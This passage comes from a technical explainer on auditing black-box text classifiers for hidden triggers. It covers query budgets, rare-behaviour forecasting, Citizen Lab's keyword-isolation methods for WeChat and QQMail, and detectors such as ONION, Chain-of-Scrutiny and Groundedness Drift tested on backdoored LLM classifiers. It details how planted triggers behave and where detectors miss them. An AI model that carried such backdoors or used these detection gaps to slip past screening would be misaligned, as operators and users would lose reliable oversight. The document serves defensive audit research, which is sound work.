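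The actual number of queries would be higher. An auditor who scans the list word by word has to guard against harmless words that look suspicious by chance, and with 50,000 words there will be many. Shihab and colleagues consider a case with 256 candidates, in which the real trigger raises the probability of an answer from 50% to 58%. The theorem gives a scale of 40,000 queries for this case, while a cautious scan takes about 1.1 million.

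The theorem also depends on each query testing only one candidate. Shihab and colleagues show how much this matters with a puzzle in which the auditor has to identify a route across an eight-by-eight grid. There are 3,432 shortest routes, but the auditor can find the right one in 14 queries by asking for each step in turn, because each early answer rules out many routes. A long list of possible triggers is therefore a problem only when the auditor has to rule them out one at a time.

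### Forecasting from near misses

A count of failures doesn't show how close the other texts came to failing. If a classifier's answers vary when the same text is resubmitted, a blatant threat that it passes once in 100 attempts is more worrying than one it never passes. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such near misses to predict failures among far more queries than the auditor can test.

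They define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces the behaviour in question. Their method has four steps:

1. The auditor measures the elicitation probability *p* of each test query, either from the probabilities the model reports or by submitting the query many times.
2. The auditor converts each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Using only the ten highest scores, the auditor fits a straight line that relates ψ to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least that high.
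4. The auditor extends the line to a share of 1/n, which gives a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n queries.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, is the reason to expect a straight line. For many distributions, the highest values follow a Gumbel distribution, in which the logarithm of the share falls linearly as the score rises.

Suppose that one text in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. Between these two thresholds, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. The method extrapolates the same proportional fall for each further tenfold increase in the number of texts, giving 3.1 for 10,000 texts and 2.0 for 100,000. The forecast elicitation probability is therefore about 4.6% for the worst of 10,000 texts and 13% for the worst of 100,000. An auditor who tested 1,000 texts would have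 a warning about texts much worse than any in the sample.

Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 requests for each substance, and in most tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% over a wider range of sample sizes and models. In a safety audit, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest.

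Auditors can use the same data to predict the chance that at least one query produces the behaviour, which can be high even when each query is unlikely to produce it. If each of 100,000 queries has a 0.001% chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

This method may miss a sharp trigger. Suppose a classifier responds to one exact phrase and treats every similar phrase normally. Texts without the phrase then have the same elicitation probabilities as they would if the trigger did not exist, so the line through the ten highest is also unchanged. In the example above, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 texts would still be 13%, even if one of them contained the phrase and the true figure was close to 100%. The straight line is reasonable for requests that vary gradually in how persuasive they are, but it cannot predict a jump caused by a phrase that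 none of the first 1,000 texts contains.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They also assume that test queries and queries in service come from the same distribution, so the method does not cover the forum where every fifth post mentions the coffee machine. It might do better with a trigger that works by degrees, such as formality, where "no violation" becomes more likely as the text becomes more formal. Some ordinary posts would be moderately formal, which would slightly raise their elicitation probabilities.

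Classifiers raise two further problems. One is, again, that they make ordinary errors. A model that refuses most harmful requests rarely outputs harmful instructions, but classifiers often give wrong labels. Among 1,000 posts, there will probably be at least ten that a classifier with a 10% error rate mislabels almost every time it sees them. Those ten would supply all the scores for the line, and since their probabilities would already be near 1, there would be nothing left to forecast. The auditor would have to choose a behaviour that is rare without the trigger, such as passing a blatant threat.

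The other problem is that probabilities are hard to measure when the classifier returns only a hard label. If it always gives the same label to the same text, every elicitation probability is 0 or 1 and there are no near misses to use. If its labels vary, the auditor has to submit each text repeatedly, and a probability of 0.1% produces an average of one failure per 1,000 submissions. Submitting 1,000 texts 1,000 times each takes a million queries, more than three times the 300,000 random texts that would probably have included the trigger. Jones and colleagues suggest saving queries by stopping early on texts that are unlikely to reach the top ten. Measurement takes far fewer queries if the service returns a score. Some methods of estimating rare events use the model's internals, which a black-box auditor doesn't have.

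## Searching for an unknown trigger and confirming a candidate

An auditor with no suspect doesn't have to wait for a trigger to turn up in random posts. Researchers who study censorship on Chinese platforms regularly find undisclosed trigger words from outside, and auditors of classifiers can adapt their procedure:

1. The auditor collects candidate triggers from news, complaints, appeals and the vocabulary of the platform's users.
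2. The auditor sends long texts that each contain many candidates.
3. When the system treats one of these texts oddly, the auditor removes parts of it, half at a time, until only the words that cause the effect remain.
4. The auditor confirms the effect on fresh texts.

Bulk testing and halving save queries, but the auditor still needs the confirmation to weed out candidates that looked suspicious by chance.

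### Where candidates come from

A search can find only triggers that appear in the auditor's texts, so its success depends largely on the choice of candidates. Citizen Lab's *One App, Two Systems* (2016) tested 26,821 keywords on WeChat, China's most popular chat app. The keywords were extracted from blocklists that other Chinese apps store on the user's device.

News articles can help auditors find words that become sensitive during an event. In *The Intermingling of State and Private Companies*, Ruan, Crete-Nishihata and colleagues (2020) studied how WeChat filtered messages about the Communist Party congress of October 2017. They collected articles about the congress from state media, international media, Hong Kong outlets and websites that gather censored material, then added the names of the 2,287 delegates. They included state media to reduce bias in the sample, and found that WeChat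 blocked neutral mentions of official policies as well as criticism.

A candidate trigger can go out of date within months. In August 2016, Citizen Lab found that WeChat blocked a combination of four phrases about a protest in Lianyungang over a feared nuclear plant. By November, WeChat no longer blocked it.

An auditor of a moderation classifier can also look for candidate triggers in appeals and complaints. Appeals point to posts that the classifier wrongly removed, so they help with triggers whose target label is "violation". Authors don't appeal when their posts wrongly stay up, so for the opposite target label the auditor needs complaints from people who reported a post and saw no action. The auditor can also take candidates from the users' vocabulary, such as slang, common misspellings and the names of companies, products and politicians. For a support desk, product codes and the names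 of price plans are good candidates. If the auditor suspects a trigger based on style, the candidate can be an instruction such as "make the post formal", which a writer applies to every test text.

### How researchers searched WeChat

WeChat blocked messages without notifying the sender or the recipient, so the researchers needed accounts at both ends of a conversation to see whether a message had arrived. At least one account had to be registered with a mainland Chinese phone number, because the filter applied only to those accounts.

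In 2016, the Citizen Lab team began by pasting a few hundred keywords at a time into a WeChat group chat. When a message failed to arrive, they sent half the list, then half of that, to narrow down the cause. They soon found messages that WeChat blocked even though it delivered each keyword separately. In one of them, the writer had a birthday on June 4, was a student and was reading a book about democracy movements. The message criticised nobody, but it contained the terms for "June 4" (the date of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre), "student" and "democracy movement", and WeChat blocked any message with all three.

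The team wrote a script that split the list of 26,821 keywords into segments of up to 100. To avoid triggering known rules again, it started a new segment whenever the next word would have triggered one, so any blocked segment had to contain a new rule. They found 95 blocked phrases and 79 blocked combinations. In one-to-one chats, the same keywords produced only two blocked terms in June 2016 and none in August, so someone who tested only those chats would have concluded that WeChat filtered almost nothing.

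For the 2017 congress, Ruan and colleagues sent whole news articles over WeChat. They posted the title and text of each article from a Canadian account to a group chat and checked whether it reached a Chinese account. The chat included a second Canadian account only to make it a group. When an article failed to arrive, the researchers deleted each half in turn to see which was necessary to trigger the block, then cut the necessary halves again, until they had the fewest characters that WeChat still blocked. They then inserted other characters at each position in what remained. If WeChat still blocked the message, that position was a boundary between two components.

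The insertions show whether a trigger is a phrase or a combination of terms. *Managing the Message*, an earlier report on the same congress by Crete-Nishihata, Ruan and colleagues (2017), gives an example of each. WeChat blocked "19th Party Congress power" only when the words appeared together, but it blocked any message that contained both "19th Party Congress" and "leak", wherever they appeared.

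Between September 22 and November 25, 2017, Ruan and colleagues found 531 blocked combinations related to the congress. About a year after the congress, 75.7% of them no longer triggered the filter. The researchers can't say what share of WeChat's rules they found, because nobody outside the company knows how many there were. According to Crete-Nishihata and colleagues, the accuracy of such results is limited by how much the tested sample overlaps with what the platform blocks. The method has stayed in use. Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023), a study of eight search platforms, includes ongoing tests with news articles.

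### Why combinations defeat simple halving

The simplest way to find the cause is to repeatedly cut the text in two and keep whichever half the system still blocks. This works when the cause is a single word, but it can fail when the system responds to a combination of words. For example, if a filter blocks any message that contains both "harbour" and "refund", and a 16-word message has "harbour" as word 5 and "refund" as word 12, the filter blocks neither half and the search stops after one cut. Two randomly placed words end up in different halves about half the time, and three words are split between the halves about three quarters of the time.

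Xiong and Knockel (2019), in *An Efficient Method to Determine which Combination of Keywords Triggered Automatic Filtering*, solve this with ideas from group testing, the study of how to find a few positive samples by testing many at once. Knockel and Ruan (2021), in *Measuring QQMail's automated email censorship in China*, give pseudocode for a variant that looks for text that stops a block. With its test reversed, the search works as follows:

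1. The researcher uses halving to find the last position from which the rest of the text, sent alone, still gets blocked. A component of the combination begins there.
2. To find where the component ends, the researcher sends a piece of text that starts at that position, separated from the rest of the message, and lengthens it until the block returns.
3. The researcher includes this component in every later message and searches the remaining text for the next one.
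4. The search ends when the filter blocks the collected components by themselves.

In the example, the filter passes words 9 to 16, blocks words 5 to 16, then passes words 7 to 16 and 6 to 16. Those four queries show that a component starts at word 5. One more query confirms that "harbour" is the whole component, and another shows that "harbour" alone isn't enough. Repeating the process with "harbour" always included finds "refund", for a total of 12 queries. In a text of 1,024 words, the same search would take at most 24 queries, because each doubling of the length adds only one query per component.

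Components can overlap, so the search for the next one resumes one character after the start of the last one, instead of after its end. An English filter for "car" and "art" might block "cart", and a search that resumed after "car" would miss "art".

The new algorithm needs on average 10.3% as many messages as the previous one, according to Xiong and Knockel's abstract. Lantern, a website that publishes findings from censorship research, gives the averages as 35.47 and 342.72 messages per article, which fits that percentage. It also reports that the older algorithm gave a wrong result in 44% of test cases, mainly because it missed components that appeared more than once in an article. If "refund" appears twice, deleting only one copy leaves the message blocked. A researcher who restores the first copy before deleting the second would wrongly conclude that neither is needed. Sending only the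 words identified as the trigger would reveal the mistake, because the filter would let them through.

Lantern says Xiong and Knockel's dataset contained 5,521 articles and 1,956 confirmed combinations, collected between September 2017 and October 2018. The paper's abstract gives neither count, so both rely on Lantern's summary. If every article had needed the average number of messages, the older algorithm would have required about 1.9 million messages in total and the new one about 196,000. The difference matters because the platforms require a real phone number to register and, according to Lantern, ban test accounts after they send a certain amount of sensitive content.

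The search in the *censored keyword isolation* code needs only a yes or no answer for each message. When an article contains several blocked combinations, the standard version returns the one whose first component comes latest in the text. An auditor should therefore remove one of that combination's words and send the article again to check whether another combination remains. The code also includes variants for filters that depend on word order.

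### When removing text switches a rule on

Halving assumes that deleting words never causes a block, but Knockel and Ruan found that it sometimes did in QQMail, the most popular email service in China. They filled test emails with tweets or with words from known blocklists, leaving out any character that would complete a rule they had already found. They sent the emails to nonexistent addresses. QQMail's server returned a different error message when it rejected the content, so they could detect a block without delivering anything to a user.

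Between April 1 and May 9, 2021, they found 173 blocked combinations. Some had known exceptions, which were other words that switched off the block when present. A single combination had up to 38 of these exceptions, from a pool of 43. Many in the pool were web addresses of link-shortening services, but it also included the name of a human rights defender.

Exceptions can cause the search to return unnecessary words. Suppose it finds that "dock" is necessary because a rule about "dock" and "strike" is blocking the text. It then deletes a word that was switching off a different rule, about "harbour" and "refund". The text can now be blocked without "dock", but the search keeps it and may return "dock", "harbour" and "refund". Sending these three words alone wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the filter does block them together. Knockel and Ruan solved this by rerunning the search on its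 own output until the output stopped changing.

A length limit can cause a similar problem. QQMail scanned only the first 102,400 bytes of a message. If an auditor tests a longer message and deletes its beginning, text that was past the limit moves into the scanned part and may cause a block. Knockel and Ruan avoided this by keeping their messages within the limit.

### Keyword filters and learned classifiers

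The filters in WeChat chat and QQMail appear to have used fixed keyword rules. Knockel and Ruan checked whether QQMail's filter used something more complicated, such as a learned model that classified whole emails. For five days they sent messages that contained a blocked combination, one of its exceptions and many random keywords. Whenever QQMail blocked a message, they traced the block to a combination that QQMail also blocked by itself, so they found no sign that the rest of the message affected the result.

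In a learned classifier, a word's effect depends on the surrounding text. A friendly phrase might change the label of a borderline insult but not of a blatant threat. A synonym may work as well as the original word, whereas a keyword filter matches only the words on its list. Several words may also each contribute a little. There is then no single minimal cause, and halving ends with a somewhat arbitrary selection.

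Bulk testing is also less reliable. A list of 100 unrelated words doesn't resemble an ordinary post, so a strange label may have nothing to do with a trigger. Candidates can also cancel out each other's effects. The auditor can reduce these problems by adding perhaps ten candidates at a time to an ordinary post with a stable label, then comparing the new label with the one for the same post plus the same number of common words. When halving the set of candidates, the auditor should keep the original post intact and can replace the removed candidates with neutral words to keep the length constant.

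The auditor also has to allow for misleading answers. If each of the 24 queries in a search has a 5% chance of giving one, the chance of getting none is 0.95^24, or about 29%. Repeating each query with three different posts and taking the majority answer raises this to about 84%, and using five posts raises it to about 97%. Using five posts takes 120 queries, still far fewer than testing each of 1,024 words separately.

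An auditor who has isolated a word can test for a keyword rule by adding the word to 50 varied posts, then trying misspellings and synonyms. If the word changes every label and none of the variants do, a keyword rule is likely. A backdoor in the model is still possible, though, because the triggers that Liu and Zou planted also worked almost every time.

The rule may also belong to a separate filter in front of the model. Architecture Digest's *Sensitive Word Matching in Vivo's Content Review System* describes how the Chinese phone maker checks text against an allowlist and a list of sensitive words before an AI model and human reviewers assess it.

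### What it costs to test candidates separately

When bulk testing works, it makes some very large searches practical. Testing every pair from a list of 50,000 words separately would take two weeks at a thousand queries a second. The auditor can instead divide the list into 1,000 groups of 50 words and send every pair of groups together as one text. This takes 499,500 texts, or about eight minutes at the same rate, and puts every pair of words into at least one text. It would find any two-word rule in a simple keyword filter, provided that no exception in the same text switched the rule off.

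With a learned classifier, the auditor may have to test each candidate separately on several posts. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, calculate how many queries are enough for this. Their auditor draws candidates at random from some source, adds each to *r* fresh texts that shouldn't receive the target label, and accepts a candidate if the share that do receive it reaches a threshold, τ. If a share ρ of the candidates in the source really work, and the auditor draws L of them, then

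probability of failure ≤ (1 − ρ)^L + 2L × e^(−2rη²).

The first term is the chance that none of the L candidates works. The second accounts for the chance of misjudging a candidate because the *r* texts happened to be unrepresentative. The calculation assumes that every candidate's true success rate is at least a margin η away from the threshold. With a threshold of 60% and η = 0.3, harmless candidates must produce the target label no more than 30% of the time and triggers at least 90% of the time.

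To keep the probability of failure at or below δ, it is enough to use

L = ln(2/δ) / ρ and r = ln(4L/δ) / (2η²),

both rounded up. If one candidate in 10,000 works, δ is 5% and η is 0.3, then

L = 10,000 × ln 40 ≈ 36,889,

r = ln(4 × 36,889 / 0.05) / 0.18 ≈ 83.

Testing 36,889 candidates on 83 texts each requires about 3.1 million queries. That takes 51 minutes at a thousand queries a second, but almost three years at one query every 30 seconds, the pace Knockel and Ruan kept to because QQMail temporarily banned faster senders. Halving the margin from 0.3 to 0.15 quadruples the number of texts per candidate to 332.

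Hwang and Seok prove that this budget is sufficient, but an auditor can often manage with less. If the source is a list of 10,000 words with one trigger, going through the list once is certain to include it, whereas random draws repeat some words and miss others. The auditor can also drop unpromising candidates early. Suppose a harmless word produces the target label 10% of the time and a trigger 90% of the time. The auditor first tries each candidate on two texts and keeps it if either gets the target label. This keeps 99% of triggers but only 19% of harmless words. Testing the remaining candidates on 83 texts brings the total to about 655,000 queries. If the auditor uses texts on which harmless words produce the target label only 1% of the time, the total falls to about 135,000.

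The auditor doesn't know ρ, the share of candidates from a source that work, beforehand. If a search finds nothing, the auditor can say that a search of this size would probably have succeeded if at least one in 10,000 candidates from this source worked. The source might still contain a rarer trigger, or no candidates of the right kind.

### When the full label helps

Most of these searches use only a yes-or-no result, such as whether the ticket went to the target queue. When it did not, knowing which queue it went to instead can reduce the number of queries.

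Suppose an auditor knows that a ticket classifier is one of 48 possible versions, each with a different trigger that sends tickets to "general feedback". The auditor also knows how every version would answer every query, but not which version is in use. If the auditor learns only whether a ticket went to "general feedback", each failed candidate trigger rules out one version, so the search can take 47 queries. Now suppose that when a candidate fails, half of the remaining versions send the ticket to "billing" and the other half send it to "delivery". Seeing which queue received the ticket then rules out half of those versions.

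Hwang and Seok construct two sets of classifiers to isolate this effect. In both sets, the same triggers work equally well, and every query produces each label equally often across the possible versions. With 48 versions, the best strategy needs at most five queries for one set and 15 for the other. In the set that needs 15, the wrong labels single out only one version at a time instead of dividing the versions in half. With yes-or-no answers, both sets need 47 queries. A label's usefulness therefore depends on which versions return it, not on how often it appears.

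The researchers also trained 168 image classifiers to behave this way, using small patterns in the corner of a photograph as triggers, and all 6,048 responses matched the design. This shows that real neural networks can have this property when they are deliberately trained to. In practice, an auditor has no list of 48 possible versions and often doesn't know the target label. Recording the full label gives no advantage when a moderation classifier has only two labels, because any output other than "no violation" must be "violation". For a classifier that sorts items into a dozen queues, recording the full label takes no extra effort, and the auditor can ignore it later.

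Hwang and Seok also count a search as successful if it finds any trigger that works often enough, even if it isn't the planted one. An audit can use the same standard to prove an effect. But the auditor shouldn't report the discovered wording as the exact trigger, since an operator who blocked only that wording might leave other triggers working.

### Confirming a candidate

Suppose the search suggests that adding "harbour" and "refund" makes a moderation classifier return "no violation" for threats. The auditor collects 30 fresh posts that the classifier labels "violation" and makes two versions of each, one with the candidate words added and one with two control words in the same places. The controls should be about as long and as rare as the candidates and fit the sentence equally well. They should also differ from post to post, in case one has an effect of its own.

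The test has to compare the version containing the candidate trigger with the control version rather than the original post. Every original post has the label "violation", so adding words can change the label in only one direction, and any errors they cause would look like a consistent effect even if they are not a trigger. The control version can get either label. If rare words in general cause the classifier to make errors, the controls will too.

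The auditor then counts only the posts whose two versions get different labels. If the candidate is no different from the controls, each such difference is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance that 20 differences all go in the suspected direction is

1 / 2^20 ≈ 0.00000095.

This is the one-sided sign test. It is one-sided because the search had already indicated which label to expect.

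The auditor also has to account for the other candidates. Among 36,889 harmless candidates tested in this way, the expected number with 20 differences in the suspected direction and none in the other is at most

36,889 / 2^20 ≈ 0.035.

The chance of any false alarm is therefore below 5%. With only 19 differences, the upper bound on that chance would be 7%. If one difference goes the other way, the auditor needs 24 in the suspected direction to keep the chance below 5%.

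Fresh posts are necessary even with this correction. A halving search chooses among all subsets of a text's words, about 10^30 for a text of 100 words, so counting only the candidates on the original list understates how much choice the auditor had. Fresh posts can't have influenced which candidate the auditor chose. If the auditor tests a single candidate on them, five differences with none in the opposite direction would meet the 5% level without further correction. Aiming for 20 is still sensible, because the whole confirmation takes only 60 queries and the result then holds even after correcting for every candidate on the list.

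As with random testing, the auditor should fix the number of posts in advance. The posts should come from different authors and cover different subjects, because thirty edited copies of one threat might share some peculiarity that makes the classifier respond to "harbour" in all of them.

A statistically significant result shows that an effect exists, but not how large it is. If the classifier clears 27 of the 30 posts with the candidate trigger, the estimated success rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 73% to 98%. This estimate applies to posts like those tested, and the auditor should report it alongside the rate for the controls.

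To test whether the combination matters, the auditor needs two more versions of each post, one with "harbour" and a control word, the other with "refund" and a control word. These raise the total to 120 queries. If only the version with both words changes the label, the trigger is the pair. Knowing this may prevent an operator from removing a rule about "refund" that has no effect by itself.

### Why the result doesn't reveal an intention

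As noted earlier, a paired test can't tell a backdoor from an accidental cause that has the same effect. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds of planting after the test = odds before × (probability of the results if planted / probability if accidental).

The fraction equals 1, so the test leaves the odds unchanged. By sending more posts, the auditor could measure the effect more precisely but not explain its origin. The odds can change only if the explanations predict different behaviour, or if the auditor has evidence from outside the classifier.

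Knockel and Ruan had this difficulty with QQMail's exceptions. They established what the exceptions did but not why they existed, and they considered three explanations. Tencent, which runs QQMail, might have let some sensitive emails through on purpose to see who was sending them. The researchers thought this unlikely because they found no pattern in which exceptions went with which combinations. The exceptions might instead have been a programming oversight, for example if a spam filter stopped the censorship check from running, but that wouldn't explain why different combinations had different exceptions. Or the exceptions might have been part of a larger system that would make sense of them, though the researchers found no sign of one in their tests.

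An obviously deliberate rule may still affect particular messages in ways nobody intended. Someone presumably wrote WeChat's rule about June 4, students and democracy movements on purpose, but probably didn't mean it to affect a message about a student's birthday. Crete-Nishihata and colleagues couldn't tell why WeChat blocked neutral references to party policy before the congress. The company might have blocked too much to avoid trouble with the authorities, or the government might have wanted less discussion of any kind.

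The content of a trigger can suggest a motive. Two of QQMail's blocked combinations insulted Tencent's founder, so Knockel and Ruan concluded that the company was partly protecting its own reputation. To look for the source of the rules, they also searched the web for two of the longest blocked phrases. The only results led to a blocklist used by a website of Riot Games, a Tencent subsidiary. This suggests that the two companies shared some material, although most of QQMail's combinations had little in common with Tencent's other known lists.

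## Screening individual decisions by their explanations

Every search described so far works only if one of the auditor's own texts contains the trigger. If the operator instead checks each decision as the classifier makes it, all ten of the day's triggered posts pass through the check. Model-level scanners, such as the one by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, are meant to determine whether a model is compromised, whereas a check on each decision only has to determine whether someone should review that decision. The operator can act on the result without knowing the trigger or who put it there. The drawback is that the day's other 999,990 posts also pass through the check.

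### Odd words, stable labels and contradictory reasoning

Some detectors look only at the text. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, rely on the fact that a meaningless word dropped into a sentence makes it less fluent. They measure fluency by perplexity, which is higher the less a language model expects the text, and give each word a score:

suspicion = perplexity of the whole text − perplexity without the word.

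If removing a word lowers a film review's perplexity from 400 to 120, ONION gives that word a score of 280. An ordinary word might score 10. ONION deletes words that score above a threshold before the text reaches the classifier, but an auditor could use the same scores to flag the text for review.

In a test on film reviews, ONION deleted the trigger word from about three quarters of the reviews that contained one. The attack succeeded on every review where ONION left the trigger in and on 18% of those where it removed the trigger. But ONION also deleted at least one word from 29% of clean reviews, and in one triggered review it removed the harmless word "screen" as well as the trigger. Deleting harmless words barely affected accuracy, so the threshold was suitable for cleaning texts. At the same rate, an auditor who flagged every text that lost a word would send 290,000 of the platform's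 million daily posts to review.

ONION did worse when the trigger was a whole sentence, probably because no single word in a fluent sentence stands out. One classifier still gave the target label to about 76% of film reviews with such a trigger. According to *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024), ONION also performs poorly when the trigger is a grammatical structure. ONION is also weak on long texts, since it has to recalculate perplexity once for every word. In *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023), it failed to protect classifiers of long film reviews at all.

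Other detectors change the input and check whether the label changes. *BBCaL* (Hu, Guan et al., 2024) adds increasing random noise to an image and records when the classifier's label first changes. For clean images, this usually happens at a moderate noise level. If the image contains a trigger that works on any image, the label tends to survive heavy noise, but if the trigger is tailored to that image, the label changes with very little noise. BBCaL therefore flags images whose labels change unusually late or unusually early. Its average AUC over nine kinds of backdoor was between 0.84 and 0.91 on three image datasets. It needs only hard labels, so it would suit a classifier that returns nothing else.

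Text is harder to degrade gradually. An auditor can delete or replace words, but a long, blatant threat may keep its label through many such edits even if it contains no trigger. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes RAP, a method designed for text. RAP adds a word chosen to lower the classifier's probability on clean texts, then flags the texts whose probability hardly moves. RAP can't be used on a service that returns only hard labels.

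*Chain-of-Scrutiny* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's answer with its reasoning. The user gets the model's ordinary answer, then asks again with a worked example that leads the model to consider each option before deciding. Another model, GPT-4 in the experiments, flags the input if the two answers differ, the reasoning contradicts the original answer, or the reasoning mentions a trigger or a special rule. On film reviews and news topics, the method caught 85% to 91% of triggered texts when GPT-4 was also the classifier, with false-positive rates of 6% to 9%. With Google's Gemini as the classifier, it caught 77% to 82%, with false-positive rates of 18% to 23%. Asking GPT-4 for its reasons without the worked example caught only 1%.

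Some false alarms arise because reasoning can change an honest model's answer. Li and colleagues suggest ignoring such changes and checking only whether the reasoning contradicts its own conclusion. This check would miss more triggered inputs, but they argue that the missed inputs would be ones where the reasoning had led the model to a correct answer.

Li and colleagues tested hidden behaviour that came from instructions in the prompt. A model may repeat such an instruction while reasoning, but a classifier that learned a trigger in training has no instruction to repeat. The researchers left learned triggers for future work, and they doubt that the method would work on models of around seven billion parameters, which may not reason well enough.

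### From faithful explanations to grounded ones

A rationale is faithful if it gives the real cause of the label. An auditor can't assume that rationales are faithful, but even an unfaithful one may differ visibly when a trigger is present.

In *When Backdoors Speak*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2025) asked language models with planted backdoors to explain their answers and examined the models' internal activity as they wrote. The paper reports that, on triggered inputs, the models relied mostly on the words they had already written in the explanation and made little use of the input. An outside auditor can't observe this activity, but can check whether the explanation has anything to do with the input.

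Groundedness Drift, a method that Liu and Zou published in August 2026, makes this check by comparing words:

1. The auditor sends the text and asks for a label and a one-sentence summary. The request doesn't tell the classifier to quote the text or reuse its words.
2. The auditor picks out the summary's content words, ignoring words such as "the" and a few that could appear in any rationale, and calculates the share that also occur in the text.
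3. The auditor splits the text into clauses and calculates the TF-IDF similarity between the summary and each clause. This is a number from 0 to 1 that is higher when the two share more words, with rare words counting for more. The auditor keeps the highest value.
4. The auditor calculates the drift:

drift = 1 − max(word overlap, TF-IDF similarity).

5. The auditor flags the decision if the drift is above the threshold for the label that the classifier gave.

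Suppose a post reads "The council cut the last bus to the hospital and never asked the nurses", and the classifier returns "no violation" with the summary "Council cut hospital bus, angering nurses". Five of the summary's six content words occur in the post (all except "angering"), so the word overlap is 5/6, or about 0.83, and the drift is at most 0.17. The TF-IDF similarity could make it lower. Now suppose another post contains a threat and a trigger, and the classifier returns "no violation" with the summary "Friendly remarks about everyday life". If none of those words occurs in the post, the drift is 1.

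The method counts only matching words, so a summary that accurately paraphrased "nurses" as "medical staff" would lose credit. Liu and Zou chose this simple measure so that the auditor wouldn't need a second model to judge meaning. The thresholds have to allow for how much the classifier normally paraphrases.

To set the thresholds, the auditor runs the same steps on a clean calibration set, a small number of inputs believed to be free of triggers. Liu and Zou used 256 texts, grouped them by the label the classifier gave, and set each label's threshold at the 95th percentile of drift in its group. If a label had fewer than four texts, they used a threshold based on the whole set. They grouped by the classifier's label because the correct label isn't known when the classifier is in use. They also kept texts that the classifier had mislabelled, so a vague summary attached to an ordinary mistake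 raises the threshold slightly and makes similar mistakes less likely to set off an alarm.

When the trigger is rare, random posts make an adequate calibration set. On the platform with ten triggered posts in a million, 256 random posts have only about a 0.3% chance of including one. But on the forum where a fifth of posts name the coffee machine, about 51 of the 256 would contain the trigger. If those 51 had the highest drift, a threshold set to flag 5% of the calibration set would flag only about 13 of them, and the detector would miss about three quarters of triggered posts.

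Groundedness Drift takes one query per text, or none if the classifier already returns a suitable rationale. Otherwise, the auditor has to add a request for a summary to the prompt, and should check that the classifier still gives the same labels as it does in service.

### How well it worked

Liu and Zou tested the method on the backdoored classifiers described earlier, which they built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They trained 120 classifiers, using three random seeds for each of the 40 combinations of model, dataset and trigger family. Their main measure was the residual success rate, the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label and pass the screen.

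Averaged over the three seeds, the residual success rate of Groundedness Drift was below 2% in 37 of the 40 combinations, and its clean false-positive rate was never above 3.7%. The table compares it with the other detectors on the Qwen classifiers, with each detector allowed a clean false-positive rate of up to 5%. Each cell gives the lowest and highest residual success rates across the four trigger families.

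| Dataset | Groundedness Drift | ONION | BBCaL | Chain-of-Scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0–0.7% | 49–100% | 100% | 42–100% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 0–0.6% | 67–99% | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| TREC (question types) | 0% | 6–100% | 100% | 53–100% |
| Jigsaw (toxic comments) | 1.3–1.9% | 68–98% | 99–100% | 89–99% |
| AG News (news topics) | 1.2–50.3% | 26–99% | 100% | 69–100% |

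Groundedness Drift had its worst result on news topics with Qwen, where 50.3% of texts containing a natural-sounding trigger sentence received the target label and passed the screen. On the Mistral classifiers, only 1% of texts with the same kind of trigger did so. Liu and Zou conclude that the problem lies in how Qwen writes its explanations, not in this kind of trigger. They may be right, but nothing in the clean results revealed the failure, and the clean false-positive rate for that combination was an unremarkable 2.7%. Anyone who uses the method on a third model could therefore miss a similar failure if they test only clean texts.

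Taking several summaries of each text may help. On one Qwen news classifier with this kind of trigger, Liu and Zou had the model write five summaries with some randomness and averaged the drift. The residual success rate was about 24%, and the method used five times as many queries.

The comparison tested the other detectors under less favourable conditions than their original tests did. BBCaL was built for images, and its adaptation to text produced many tied scores. Because Liu and Zou flagged only scores strictly above the cutoff, BBCaL flagged no clean texts on the Qwen classifiers and almost no triggered ones. Its scores still contained some signal. For one trigger family on Rotten Tomatoes, its AUC was 0.068, meaning it nearly always ranked clean texts as more suspicious than triggered ones. Reversing the score would have given an AUC of about 0.93, but an auditor with only clean texts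 couldn't have known to reverse it. Chain-of-Scrutiny was used on small models with triggers learned in training, the case that Li and colleagues had doubts about.

Liu and Zou chose the cutoffs for these other detectors using the scores of the clean test texts. An operator couldn't do this in service, so the detectors' results don't predict what an operator would get. The method doesn't put these detectors at a disadvantage, since it keeps each of them within the allowed false-positive rate on those texts.

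The same doubt applies to part of the result for Groundedness Drift. Liu and Zou say in their main text that its thresholds came from the 256 calibration texts, but in an appendix they say the main comparison used after-the-fact cutoffs for every detector. If the appendix is correct, the 3.7% figure doesn't test how well a threshold set on 256 texts carries over to new ones. The experiment with five summaries did use thresholds from the calibration texts, and its clean false-positive rate reached 7% when they averaged the drift. An operator should therefore plan for a rate somewhat above 3.7% until a trial on its own posts shows otherwise.

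No independent team appears to have replicated these results yet. Replication would be especially useful on larger models and on backdoors planted by someone other than the detector's designers.

Groundedness Drift does not help with a service that returns only hard labels either. The auditor can then use only the text itself and the stability of the label, and two of the weakest columns in the table are based on these signals.

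### When the summary fits but the label is wrong

A summary can fit the text and still not support the label. Suppose a classifier labels a threat "no violation" and summarises it as "The writer promises to wait outside his house". The summary's drift from the post is low because it uses the post's words. Only comparing the summary with the label would reveal the mismatch.

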